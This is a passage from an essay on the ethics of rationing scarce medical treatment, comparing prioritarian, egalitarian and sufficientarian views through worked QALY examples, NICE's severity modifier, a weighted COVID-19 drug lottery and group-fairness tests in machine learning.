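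absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc, and proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) / Qh.

Three more invented patients show how far these meanings differ. E is 70 and will die within weeks. F is 25 and feels well, but has a disease that will slowly get worse. G is 45, was gravely ill for most of those years, and now has a milder condition.

| Patient | QALYs so far | QALYs to come without treatment | Normal QALYs to come | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Lifetime QALYs without treatment |
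|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 66 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 66 |
| F | 25 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 45 |
| G | 15 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 38% | 35 |

E is the sickest now and has the largest proportional shortfall, F has the largest absolute shortfall, and G has the worst life as a whole. Each of them comes first on some reading of "priority to the worse off", so a hospital that adopts the phrase as its policy still has to choose between them.

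Parfit distinguishes between being worse off over a whole life, being worse off at a particular time, and having more urgent needs. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment brings so little relief that everybody involved would prefer a holiday. Someone who still chooses the treatment gives a smaller benefit to people whose lives are better overall. Parfit does not find this view absurd, but he sets it aside as different from the one he is discussing.

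Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reject sickest-first allocation as inherently flawed, but think that putting the youngest first does recognise the claims of the worst off, because the young have had the least life. Adler also favours considering whole lives. This makes sense if we want to know whose life has gone badly, since a good week in hospital doesn't compensate for decades of illness. However, it is hard to apply because hospital records seldom contain a patient's quality of life since birth. Calculating shortfall requires only a forecast and a table of normal life expectancy and health, which may be one reason public agencies use it.

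### Severity weights in practice

The best-documented example comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new treatments the NHS in England should fund, mainly by comparing their extra cost with the QALYs they add. Since January 2022, NICE has multiplied those QALYs by a severity weight, the "severity modifier". A treatment gets the higher of the two weights for which its patients qualify (Wailoo, 2024, *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*).

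| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

These weights affect how much the NHS will pay. NICE (2026) puts its usual limit at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. At the top of that range, a weight of 1.7 allows a treatment to cost £59,500 for each QALY it actually produces.

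Wailoo's worked example concerns patients aged 20 who could normally expect 60 more years in full health. Their illness leaves them with 50 years at a quality weight of 0.5, or 25 QALYs. The absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs, which would qualify for the highest weight, and the proportional shortfall is 0.58. However, the example leaves out discounting to keep the arithmetic simple. NICE discounts future QALYs at 3.5% a year, which reduces the 60 QALYs to about 25 and the 25 to about 12. The absolute shortfall is then about 13, enough only for the weight of 1.2.

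The discount rate therefore affects who counts as severely ill. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* reports that the Treasury will lower its standard rate from 3.5% to 3.0%. If NICE did the same, the shortfall in this example would rise to about 15 QALYs without any change in the patients' illness.

In August 2026, NICE adopted a new set of quality-of-life values derived from a survey of the British public. The cut-offs and multipliers stayed the same when Wailoo updated the guide in September. Before the change, NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reviewed 57 past decisions and found that the new values would have lowered the severity weight in two. Most severity weights depend on proportional shortfall, which the new values affect less than they affect absolute shortfall.

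Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE chose the modifier's cut-offs and weights by analysing 364 past decisions, so that the average weight per decision would stay about the same. NICE did not derive the weights from a value of γ or from a survey of what people consider fair. The modifier replaced an "end-of-life" rule that gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. The aim of the change was to spread the same extra money over more conditions. In the first 91 decisions under the new rule, 65% of treatments got no extra weight, 24% got 1.2 and 11% got 1.7. The average was 1.125, compared with 1.119 in the decisions NICE had used to design the rule.

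Using both kinds of shortfall markedly affects who benefits. Wailoo and colleagues found that absolute shortfall exceeded 18 QALYs only in decisions where patients started treatment before age 20. Proportional shortfall was highest, on average, soon after age 60. Few 65-year-olds have 12 discounted QALYs left to lose, but a person of that age can easily lose 95% of what remains.

Norway and the Netherlands have each settled on only one of the measures. In 2015, a Norwegian expert group proposed sorting conditions into six classes by absolute shortfall, from below 4 QALYs to 20 or more, with weights rising from 1 to 3. The government accepted absolute shortfall as a measure of severity but did not set the weights. The Dutch National Health Care Institute chose proportional shortfall, with limits of €20,000 per QALY for shortfalls between 0.1 and 0.4, €50,000 up to 0.7, and €80,000 above that.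 The Norwegian measure puts F first among our three patients, and the Dutch measure puts E first. Neither favours G, because shortfall excludes past health.

None of these schemes is strictly prioritarian in Parfit's sense. Shortfall compares patients' health with that of other people their age. If an epidemic made the general population sicker, a patient's shortfall would shrink and their claim would weaken, although they would be no better off. NICE's multiplier also applies equally to the whole gain, whereas on an Atkinson curve the first year gained counts for more than the tenth.

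The difference matters for our original four candidates. NICE applies its modifier to treatments for groups, but suppose a hospital used the same table to choose between individuals. All four will die now without treatment, so each has a proportional shortfall of 100% and a weight of 1.7. Equal weights leave the ranking unchanged, so B is still chosen, as on the utilitarian view.

### How much priority the public wants

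If neither philosophers nor health agencies can say what γ should be, one option is to ask the public. For *Eliciting the level of health inequality aversion in England* (2017), Robson, Asaria and colleagues surveyed 246 people online. Respondents chose between health programmes that brought different gains to the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median answers implied a γ of 10.95. With that γ and the actual gap in healthy life expectancy, a gain to the poorest fifth would count six to seven times as much as an equal gain to the richest.

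The multiple is easier to interpret than the parameter. Differences in average health between large groups are fairly small, so only a high γ turns them into a large difference in weight. Someone with 62 QALYs would get about seven times the weight of someone with 74. If we applied the same γ to our candidates, a small gain to A would count more than 20,000 times as much as a small gain to B, and few respondents probably wanted that. The questions were also about rich and poor people, so the answers probably reflect views about poverty as well as ill health.

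Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, asked about severity directly, using person trade-offs. Respondents said how many patients with one condition would have to benefit to match the value of helping a given number with another. If helping 100 very sick patients seems as good as helping 200 who are less sick, the implied weight is 2. Respondents also said where they would draw the line for a "severe" and a "very severe" condition. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, which summarizes the results from 997 people, reports average answers of about 50% and 65% proportional shortfall. NICE draws its lines at 85% and 95%.

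*Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, which analyses 990 complete responses, reports that the median value of a health gain in respondents' trade-offs rose with severity but levelled off beyond a shortfall of 65%. This median was higher than NICE's weight at almost every level of severity. An Atkinson curve doesn't level off, so either respondents are not consistent prioritarians or they found it hard to distinguish between very bad conditions.

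Hayes and colleagues disclose that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry commissioned and funded this research. The association's members would profit from higher weights, though this doesn't make the answers wrong. However, the Office of Health Economics, which also carried out the 2024 survey, notes that earlier British studies had typically found no public support for giving extra weight to treating one severely ill group, patients at the end of life.

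The estimates range from no premium to a weight of about seven, but they cannot be averaged into a single γ because they concern different groups and different ideas of disadvantage. In NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), staff recommended leaving the modifier unchanged while research on public preferences continued. A larger study entered its main phase in January 2026, and its final report is due at the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

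### Choices within a single life

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to the prioritarian view even if we can find the right γ. They imagine a healthy young adult who will soon develop either a slight or a very severe impairment, with equal probability, and who has to choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would cure the slight impairment, and the other would make the very severe one somewhat less bad. Suppose she is rationally indifferent between them when considering only her own interests. A stranger choosing on her behalf could reasonably be indifferent too.

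Now suppose the stranger is choosing for a group of people, half of whom will certainly develop the slight impairment and half the very severe one. Many people think the stranger should now help those who will be worse off. The benefits are the same size as before, but the people who lose out are now different from those who gain. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that prioritarians cannot explain why this difference matters. The prioritarian formula gives extra weight to the worse outcome in both cases, so by that formula the stranger should favour the treatment for the severe impairment even when only one person is involved.

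It can also recommend something that is worse for that person. Suppose a patient has an even chance of 25 or 64 lifetime QALYs, and that her expected QALYs measure how good her prospects are. One drug would raise the lower outcome to 36, and another would raise the higher one to 80. The first adds 5.5 expected QALYs and the second adds 8, so the second is better for her. But with γ = 0.5, the first adds 0.50 to the expected value of g and the second adds 0.47. A doctor who followed the formula would therefore give her the first drug, even though it is worse for her and nobody else benefits.

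Some prioritarians accept this result. *The Priority View* (2018), a defence against Otsuka and Voorhoeve, returns to Parfit's point that what matters is being worse off than one could have been, which can happen to someone with no one else around. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, argues that the view responds to the separateness of persons rather than ignoring it. This helps explain why the worse off get extra weight when patients compete, but it helps less with the single patient, who has good reason to ask why her doctor should prefer the drug with the worse prospects.

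Another reply is that the view ranks outcomes and does not by itself settle what a doctor should do. The doctor may have a separate reason to act on the patient's interests as she sees them. This is plausible for one patient, but it leaves the principle incomplete, because almost every medical decision involves risk. Prioritarians can instead apply g to each person's expected well-being, which removes the conflict in one-person cases but ignores how unequal the final outcomes may be.

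A hospital might reasonably use severity weights to decide which patient gets a scarce bed, but the objection implies that it should not use them in software that recommends a treatment to an individual, because that patient bears both the gains and the losses. When patients compete, Otsuka and Voorhoeve also favour extra concern for the worse off. They think this concern depends partly on how a person fares compared with the others whose interests are at stake, whereas Parfit wanted to leave out such comparisons.

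## The egalitarian view, which seeks equal outcomes or equal chances

Prioritarians ask only how badly off each person is. Egalitarians also compare people with one another, though they disagree about which comparison matters. Some want people's lives to go equally well, some put the worst-off person first, and others want people with equal claims to have equal chances. Among our four candidates, putting the worst-off first selects A, while giving equal chances requires a lottery. Equalizing outcomes selects A or C, depending on how we measure equality.

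### Equality as a kind of fairness

Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, treats equality as part of fairness. He thinks it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. His *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014) gives the example of a girl who gets one piece of candy while another gets two. She will protest at once. Her piece is no smaller because the other girl has two, so her complaint must be about the comparison.

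Temkin doesn't object to every inequality. He sees nothing unfair in parents freely making sacrifices so that their children will be better off than they are. But he thinks people born into poverty or with a severe disability do have a complaint, because they did nothing to cause their disadvantage. The same is often true of people in ill health, so health care is one of the better cases for the egalitarian view. Temkin also thinks any reasonable egalitarian is a pluralist, who values equality alongside other things and may not rank it highest.

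To apply the view, we need a measure of inequality. The table shows our candidates' lifetime QALYs after each possible choice, along with two common measures of inequality. One of them, the Gini coefficient, expresses the gaps between candidates relative to the average.

| Treated | A | B | C | D | Average gap between two candidates | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 50 | 24 | 62 | 23.0 | 0.213 |
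| B | 20 | 64 | 24 | 62 | 28.3 | 0.250 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 36 | 62 | 23.3 | 0.208 |
| D | 20 | 50 | 24 | 71 | 29.8 | 0.271 |
| Nobody | 20 | 50 | 24 | 62 | 25.3 | 0.244 |

Treating A leaves the smallest average gap, but treating C produces the lowest Gini coefficient because it also raises the average. Temkin argues that several measures each capture something plausible about why inequality is bad. One is the gap between the worst-off person and the average, which treating A would reduce from 19 QALYs to 16.5 and treating anyone else would widen.

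### The worst-off person first

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, and he ranked it below fair equality of opportunity, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out. Economists turned the idea into a general rule called maximin, which chooses the outcome that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. If the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally badly off, a variant called leximin compares the next worst-off, and so on up.

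If A gets the treatment, the lowest total among the four is C's 24 QALYs. If anyone else gets it, the lowest is A's 20, so leximin ranks A first. If A were too ill to treat, C would rank first, because treating C would raise the second-lowest total from 24 to 36. B would come next and D last.

The best argument for this ranking is based on the complaints people could make. If the hospital treats A, everyone it passes over will still have had at least 24 QALYs, but if it passes over A, A will die with only 20 so that it can help someone who has already had more. However, leximin doesn't take into account the size of the gain. It would still rank A first if treatment gave A one more day and B fourteen more years, which few people would accept.

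The result also depends on what we count. If only future health matters, all four candidates have zero without treatment, so three will have zero whoever is treated. Leximin then favors treating B, who would have the most future health if treated. So a hospital that counts only future health could adopt leximin and still make the utilitarian choice in cases like this one.

### Equal chances

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines someone who owns a small supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five strangers need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask who they are worse for. David loses as much by dying as any of the five would, and no one suffers all five deaths. Taurek thinks David would wrong nobody by using the drug himself if he owned it, and that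 an owner who cared about David could also give it to him. An owner without that attachment might toss a coin, which would give each of the six a 50% chance of surviving.

According to the philosopher Ben Bradley, the principle behind the coin flip seems to be that each person should get the greatest chance of survival compatible with everyone else having the same chance. Taken literally, this has the awkward consequence that nobody should be treated if one patient on a waiting list has a tissue type no donor can match. That patient's chance is zero, so everyone else's would have to be zero too.

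Another objection to tossing a coin is that it saves three people on average, when the owner could save five for certain. Kamm and Scanlon have both argued that it fails to give each person's life its due. A coin toss is fair when one person is on each side, but if a second person joins one side and the owner still tosses a coin, that person's presence has made no difference. Behind a veil of ignorance, each of the six would have a five-in-six chance of survival if the owner saved the greater number, but only a one-in-two chance if the owner tossed a coin.

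These arguments show that numbers matter without showing that chances are worthless. Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that we don't have to choose between numbers and chances. When each organ can save only one person, we can't use a preference for saving more people to decide who gets it.

John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) gives the best-known account of why a lottery might be more than a way to break ties. Broome distinguishes claims, which are reasons owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving that person a good. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Two patients cannot share a heart, but a lottery can give each a chance of getting it, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the heart. People with equal claims should have equal chances, and people with stronger claims should have better ones. He accepts that the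 harm a lottery would do can outweigh fairness.

With equal chances, our four candidates would gain 10.25 QALYs on average, compared with 14 if the hospital treats B. If a larger possible gain makes a claim stronger, the chances could instead be proportional to the gains, at about 15% for A, 34% for B, 29% for C and 22% for D. The average gain would then rise to 11.1 QALYs. Broome's theory explains why a lottery should have weights but doesn't specify them, and they would be different again if need or past health also affects the strength of claims.

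A sceptic can reply that a chance is worth nothing to the patients who lose the draw, since they die just as they would have if a doctor had chosen someone else. Whether their earlier chance makes up for this depends on whether we judge fairness by people's prospects (ex ante) or by how they end up (ex post). Either way, lotteries are hard to manipulate, and they suit cases where the forecasts are too rough to separate the candidates. However, language models tend not to use them when asked to ration.

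### A weighted lottery for a COVID-19 drug

In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a health system with 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 courses of an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. More than 200,000 UPMC patients might have qualified for it. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC chose among them.

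The planners rejected first-come, first-served allocation and referral by doctors because they expected both to widen existing disparities. Instead, they searched medical records for everyone eligible and entered the 10,834 patients with the weakest immunity in a lottery. The 1,800 who lived in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods received two entries each. Pennsylvania did not allow allocation by race (UPMC, 2023).

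There were 12,634 entries for 450 courses, so the chance of winning was about 3.6% with one entry and 7.1% with two. An unweighted draw would have given everyone a 4.2% chance. The results were close to the weighted odds, but most winners never got the drug.

| Group | Entered the lottery | Offered the drug | Received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 1,800 | 131 (7.3%) | 36 (2.0%) |
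| Other neighbourhoods | 9,034 | 319 (3.5%) | 89 (1.0%) |
| Black patients | 767 | 41 (5.3%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| White patients | 9,822 | 402 (4.1%) | 118 (1.2%) |

Of the 450 winners, 181 declined, staff could not reach 86, and 46 turned out to be ineligible at the time. As the planners intended, the second entry helped residents of poorer neighbourhoods, who were twice as likely as others to receive the drug. It also produced more offers to Black patients than an unweighted draw would have. But staff reached fewer of the Black winners, and those they reached were less likely to accept, so Black patients were about a third as likely as White patients to receive the drug. That figure rests on only three people, but it shows how a group can still be less likely to receive a drug after a lottery has improved its odds of being offered it.

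The scheme tested equal chances only in part. UPMC used medical risk to decide who could enter, and it gave the second entry both to reduce disparities in deaths and for the utilitarian reason that people in crowded housing were more likely to catch and spread the virus. The stakes were also lower than with organs, since new supplies arrived about every two weeks and everyone in the first group eventually got an offer. *Breaking Barriers* reports that Massachusetts, which was rationing similar drugs, advised hospitals to put higher-risk patients first and, if supplies still fell short, to hold a lottery with 20% of doses set aside for vulnerable populations.

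### Luck and predicted behaviour

Temkin objects to people being worse off "through no fault or choice of their own". This condition is central to luck egalitarians, who think society should correct inequalities that come from bad luck but has less reason to correct those that come from people's choices. On this view, a patient whose liver failed because of an inherited disease has a stronger claim to a transplant than one whose liver failed because of voluntary heavy drinking.

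Prediction models also raise the question of whether a hospital may hold future behaviour against a patient. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, compare two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver in the first year, one because of their immune system and the other because they are unlikely to take the necessary medication.

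A utilitarian would treat the two patients alike, because the expected loss is the same. A luck egalitarian might want to give the second patient lower priority, but this is hard to justify, because on the usual view people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew about the risk and could control what they did. A patient who is refused a liver because of predicted drinking may die before having a chance to drink or abstain, so the hospital would in effect be punishing something that hasn't happened.

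One answer is that some patients are responsible in advance for the later behaviour because they have already acted, knowingly and freely, in ways that make it more likely. But if they were addicted, those choices may not have been fully free. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues conclude that responsibility is a poor basis for using such predictions, but they still support using them because they increase the benefit from each organ.

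Prediction errors matter differently to utilitarians and luck egalitarians. The paper cites a model of harmful drinking after a transplant that would rank a patient who will drink as higher risk than one who won't about 69% of the time, which is close to the paper's estimate for the MELD liver score. Of every 100 patients the model flagged, about 82 went on to drink harmfully. A utilitarian can accept the 18 errors if the policy saves more life overall. For a luck egalitarian, those 18 people are worse off through no fault of their own, which is the kind of inequality the theory was meant to prevent.

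Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues also surveyed 172 British adults. About three-quarters thought that lower predicted alcohol use should raise a patient's priority, but only 21% said the same of a larger predicted contribution to society. In a separate question, 92% agreed with giving lower priority to a patient whose immune system was likely to attack the liver, compared with 70% when the patient was unlikely to take medication. Both descriptions said that the prediction came from a genetic test. Nobody chooses their genes, so a luck egalitarian would have little reason to blame the patient who was unlikely to take medication. Some respondents may have doubted that a genetic test can predict whether people take their pills, which could explain the difference without any view about responsibility.

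### Levelling down

In the table of outcomes for our four candidates, treating nobody leaves a smaller average gap than treating B. So someone who values equal outcomes seems to think letting all four die would be better in one respect, even though it would be worse for B and better for no one. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection.

Pluralists reply that they wouldn't choose this outcome, because they value people's welfare as well as equality, and B's 14 QALYs easily outweigh a slightly wider gap. This answers the charge that egalitarians would withhold the treatment. Critics say it doesn't address their objection, which is that there is nothing good about the more equal outcome.

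Temkin responds by attacking the criticism's assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. He calls this assumption the Slogan and argues that it would also rule out other ideals that people take seriously. For example, many think it bad if wicked people flourish while good people suffer, even when a fairer arrangement would benefit nobody. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) defends the Slogan and argues that most of these other ideals, including freedom and rights, are compatible with it.

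Temkin also challenges prioritarians with Ingmar Persson's argument that their view is impersonal too, because the extra value they place on helping the worse off is not a further benefit to anybody. This is a fair point against a prioritarian who relies on the Slogan. But prioritarians see nothing good in levelling down, so they still avoid the original objection.

Egalitarians can also avoid the levelling-down objection by explaining more carefully why inequality is bad. Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, object to unequal treatment as a wrong and need not say, as telic egalitarians do, that equality itself improves the outcome. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, thinks the most plausible versions of egalitarianism fit neither category, and asks first in what ways inequality is bad. For example, it can create stigma or allow some people to dominate others, and removing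 such an inequality usually benefits someone. This convincingly explains why a hospital should not have a separate, shabbier entrance for poor patients, but it gives less help in choosing between candidates for one liver.

### Equality between groups in machine learning

Software developers can level down without intending to, because they usually test a model for fairness by comparing groups. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires equal recall, meaning that the model correctly identifies the same share of people with a condition in each group.

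*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White ones. Developers can lower the threshold for classifying Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If there is still a gap in recall, the share of cancers found, when the false alarms become too many, developers can close it by relabelling some White patients as low-risk. The model then misses more cancers among White patients than before and finds no more among Black patients.

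This happens because developers typically look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness test. Relabelling the patients whose predictions are least certain reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close the gap is to change some labels in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard data about incomes and credit. Both toolkits reduced the gap partly by lowering the results of the group that had been doing better. The authors call the field's approach "strict egalitarianism by default" because few developers decided that equality was the only thing that mattered.

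The tests don't prove that the losses were avoidable, as the authors acknowledge. The objection is also weaker for some allocation systems than for screening. If a hospital has 30 beds and selects fewer patients from one group, it can give the freed beds to patients from the other group, who gain from the redistribution. The hospital levels down only if it leaves beds empty or withholds something, such as a scan or a warning, that it could have given without taking it from anyone else.

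*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* places the usual fairness tests in a wider framework, in which developers have to choose how to measure benefit, which groups to compare, which features give people different claims, and what pattern the benefits should follow. The standard tests all use equality as the pattern and differ mainly in the other choices. Equal opportunity, for instance, compares groups by looking only at people who actually have the condition or would do well.

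The thesis illustrates this with a drug for patients who have a year to live. Without the drug, they lose 0.4 of a year of full health to their illness. With it, they lose nothing if they tolerate it, but 0.8 if they suffer side effects. So the drug either gains them 0.4 or loses them 0.4. Suppose there is plenty of the drug, and a model chooses whom to treat in two groups of 100 patients. In both groups, it misses 25% of those who would tolerate the drug and wrongly treats 25% of those who would not.

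| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the drug | 80 | 40 |
| Treated and helped | 60 | 30 |
| Treated and harmed | 5 | 15 |
| Average benefit per patient | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The error rates are equal, but the average benefit in Group 1 is more than three times as large. Better prediction cannot remove the difference, since even a perfect model would raise Group 2's average only to 0.16. To equalise the benefits without improving the model, the hospital could withhold the drug from 40 patients in Group 1 whom it would have helped. Both groups would then average 0.06, but the error rates would no longer be equal and nobody would be better off.

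The thesis gives a formal criterion for each pattern. Let U₁ and U₂ be the average benefits of people with equal claims in the two groups.

| Pattern | Criterion | Verdict on lowering Group 1 from 0.22 to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | U₁ = U₂ | In favour |
| Maximin | Make the lower of U₁ and U₂ as high as possible | Indifferent |
| Prioritarian | Maximise k × (lower average) + (higher average), with k greater than 1 | Against |
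| Sufficientarian | U₁ and U₂ both reach a threshold t | Indifferent |

Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally because the worse-off group has 0.06 in both. Leximin would break the tie against the change. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) describes a compromise that requires equal benefits but forbids any group from falling below what it would have had without the fairness rule. No policy can meet both conditions in this example, because Group 2 cannot reach 0.22.

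All these criteria compare group averages, which leaves out much of what egalitarians and prioritarians care about. A very sick patient in the better-off group gets no extra weight, and two groups can have equal averages while people within each group fare very differently. The cost-based algorithm discussed earlier underestimated illness among the sickest patients of both races, so equal averages would not have been enough to protect them.

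Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers set a minimum rate for each group instead of a maximum gap between groups. For example, a cancer model might have to find at least 85% of cases in every group. Developers could then meet the rule by improving detection in the group the model served badly, but not by letting it miss more cancers in the other group.

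## The sufficientarian view, which brings people up to enough

A minimum rate for each group is a standard that every group has to meet, rather than a comparison between groups. Sufficientarians apply the same idea to individuals, using a threshold that defines how much is enough. If the threshold is 70 lifetime QALYs, one version of the view implies treating D, whom the Atkinson formula never selects, and another implies treating B.

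### Enough instead of equal

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He thought that people who complain about inequality are usually troubled by some people having too little, rather than by inequality itself. By his definition, people have enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be, even though they might enjoy having more. Frankfurt argued that once everyone has enough, it makes no moral difference that some have more than others.

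He supported this with a rationing example. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. Equal shares would give everyone four units, and all ten would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save them. An egalitarian can reply that a lottery for the eight places would keep everyone's chances equal, but the example still shows that a share below the threshold can be worth nothing.

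Roger Crisp reached a similar view in 2003 by objecting to prioritarianism. Suppose ten rich people have a well-being of 80 and ten thousand super-rich people have 90, and we can give some fine wine to one group or the other. A prioritarian has to say that a benefit to one of the rich matters slightly more than an equal benefit to one of the super-rich. Crisp sees no reason to accept this, because everyone involved is doing so well. He concludes that only people who are badly off should have priority. He explains this by imagining an impartial observer who puts herself in everyone's place and feels compassion for people who are doing badly, but not for those who have enough.

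Crisp also thinks that prioritarianism, like utilitarianism, can favor small benefits to many people over large benefits to a few. Under one set of weights he considers, raising ten people's welfare from 1 to 51 has a weighted value of 37,750, while raising 15,000 people's from 98 to 99 has a value of 45,000. Giving very good chocolates to the well-off group would then outweigh relieving the misery of the ten. Crisp's own rule avoids this by giving people below a threshold absolute priority over those above it, unless the benefit to them is trivial. The rule gives no priority among people above the threshold, but among those below it, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

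Giving absolute priority to people below the threshold can mean forgoing large benefits to people above it. With a threshold of 25, Crisp's rule would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this, but a health service could hardly do so. There will always be some patients with rare diseases who could gain a little at enormous cost, and everyone above the threshold would have to wait until the service had done all it could for them.

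### Inequality above the line

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separated two claims that Frankfurt had treated as one. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that once they do, distributive requirements such as equality or priority no longer apply.

Casal argues against the negative thesis by imagining a hospital that has already given every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a huge donation that pays for delicious meals, films and rooms for visitors. Casal says the administrators would be acting unfairly if they arbitrarily gave all of this to a few patients. Timmer (2024), in *The sufficiency theory of justice and the allocation of health resources*, notes that some sufficientarians would deny that this is a matter of justice. That reply is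 hard to accept, since the patients left out would surely want a reason, and already having enough is not a reason for others to get more. According to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

The negative thesis has harsher effects when the good is a matter of life and death. If 60 lifetime QALYs were enough, D, with 62, would have no claim of justice to treatment, even though D would die without it. Crisp avoids the harshest results by counting a person's present condition as well as their life as a whole. In one of his examples, a woman whose life has gone very well is dying in pain over several days. He thinks compassion favours relieving her pain over giving a small lasting benefit to someone whose life has been much worse. A hospital that recorded only lifetime QALYs would overlook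 the present suffering on which her claim rests.

Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, replaces the negative thesis with a weaker "shift thesis". On this view, we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and once they do, our reasons for benefiting them further change in kind but need not disappear. A sufficientarian can then agree with Casal about the donation while still putting medicine before films.

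### Two ways to count

Even people who agree on the threshold can disagree about what to do with it. Let uᵢ be person i's lifetime QALYs and t the threshold. A head count would

maximise N = the number of people with uᵢ ≥ t.

The alternative is to add up how far people fall short, counting zero for anyone who has reached the threshold:

minimise S = Σ max(0, t − uᵢ).

With t = 70, the two rules give different answers for our candidates.

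| Treated | People with at least 70 QALYs | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 118 |
| B | 0 | 110 |
| C | 0 | 112 |
| D | 1 | 116 |
| Nobody | 0 | 124 |

The head count picks D, who would go from 62 to 71 and is the only candidate who can cross the threshold. B would gain more but would reach only 64, so that gain doesn't count under this rule. The shortfall rule counts all 14 of B's QALYs but only 8 of D's 9, because the last one lies above the threshold.

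The instruction to make sure people have enough could refer to either of these rules. It could mean that having enough is something each person either achieves or doesn't, or that deprivation is bad and should be reduced. Timmer illustrates the difference with two people and a threshold of 10. A head count ranks levels of 1 and 10 above levels of 9 and 9, while someone who wants to help those below the line would arguably prefer 9 and 9. Timmer thinks the answer depends on what the threshold stands for. If 10 is the minimum for survival, both people die at 9, and the head count is right. The same was true of Frankfurt's medicine. But nothing special happens to a person at 70 QALYs, so it is hard to see why the step from 69 to 70 should matter more than fourteen years of B's life.

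Both rules are special cases of the formula W = Σ g(uᵢ). For the head count, g is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. For the shortfall rule, g is min(u, t), which rises in a straight line up to the threshold t and then stays flat. The shortfall rule is therefore utilitarian below the threshold, which is why it chooses B.

### Where to draw the line

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of rule.

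| Threshold in lifetime QALYs | Head count picks | Shortfall rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | A or C | A |
| 35 | C | C |
| 60 | B | C |
| 70 | D | B |
| 80 | No preference | B |

A designer could therefore justify treating any of the four by moving the threshold. Crisp suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone, and plausibly more than enough. If that means 80 QALYs, none of our candidates can reach it, so a head count cannot rank them. Crisp's own principle still would, because it gives more weight to people who are further below the threshold. The fair innings version, which sets the threshold at a normal lifespan, bears most directly on age.

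Philosophers who apply the idea to health usually have in mind a health service's whole budget rather than a queue for one treatment. Carina Fourie and Annette Rid collected much of this work in *What Is Enough?* (2017). In the version Timmer examines, justice requires equal access to adequate health. If the standard is too low, people will have to pay for care they need or rely on charity. If it is too high, health care will take money from schools and housing. Thomas Schramme proposes a modest standard, limited to the basic health needs of a decent life. Such standards are attractive partly because a health service could meet them, whereas a service that aims to maximise health can always find more to spend money on.

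Critics say that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Some sufficientarians reply that prioritarians face the same problem, which is fair, because nobody has found the correct γ either. But a threshold is much more sensitive to errors about individuals. If treatment would add 7.9 QALYs for D instead of the forecast 9, D would end at 69.9, and the head count would give no reason to treat D. An error of that size would not change the choice at γ = 1.

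### Too far below to count

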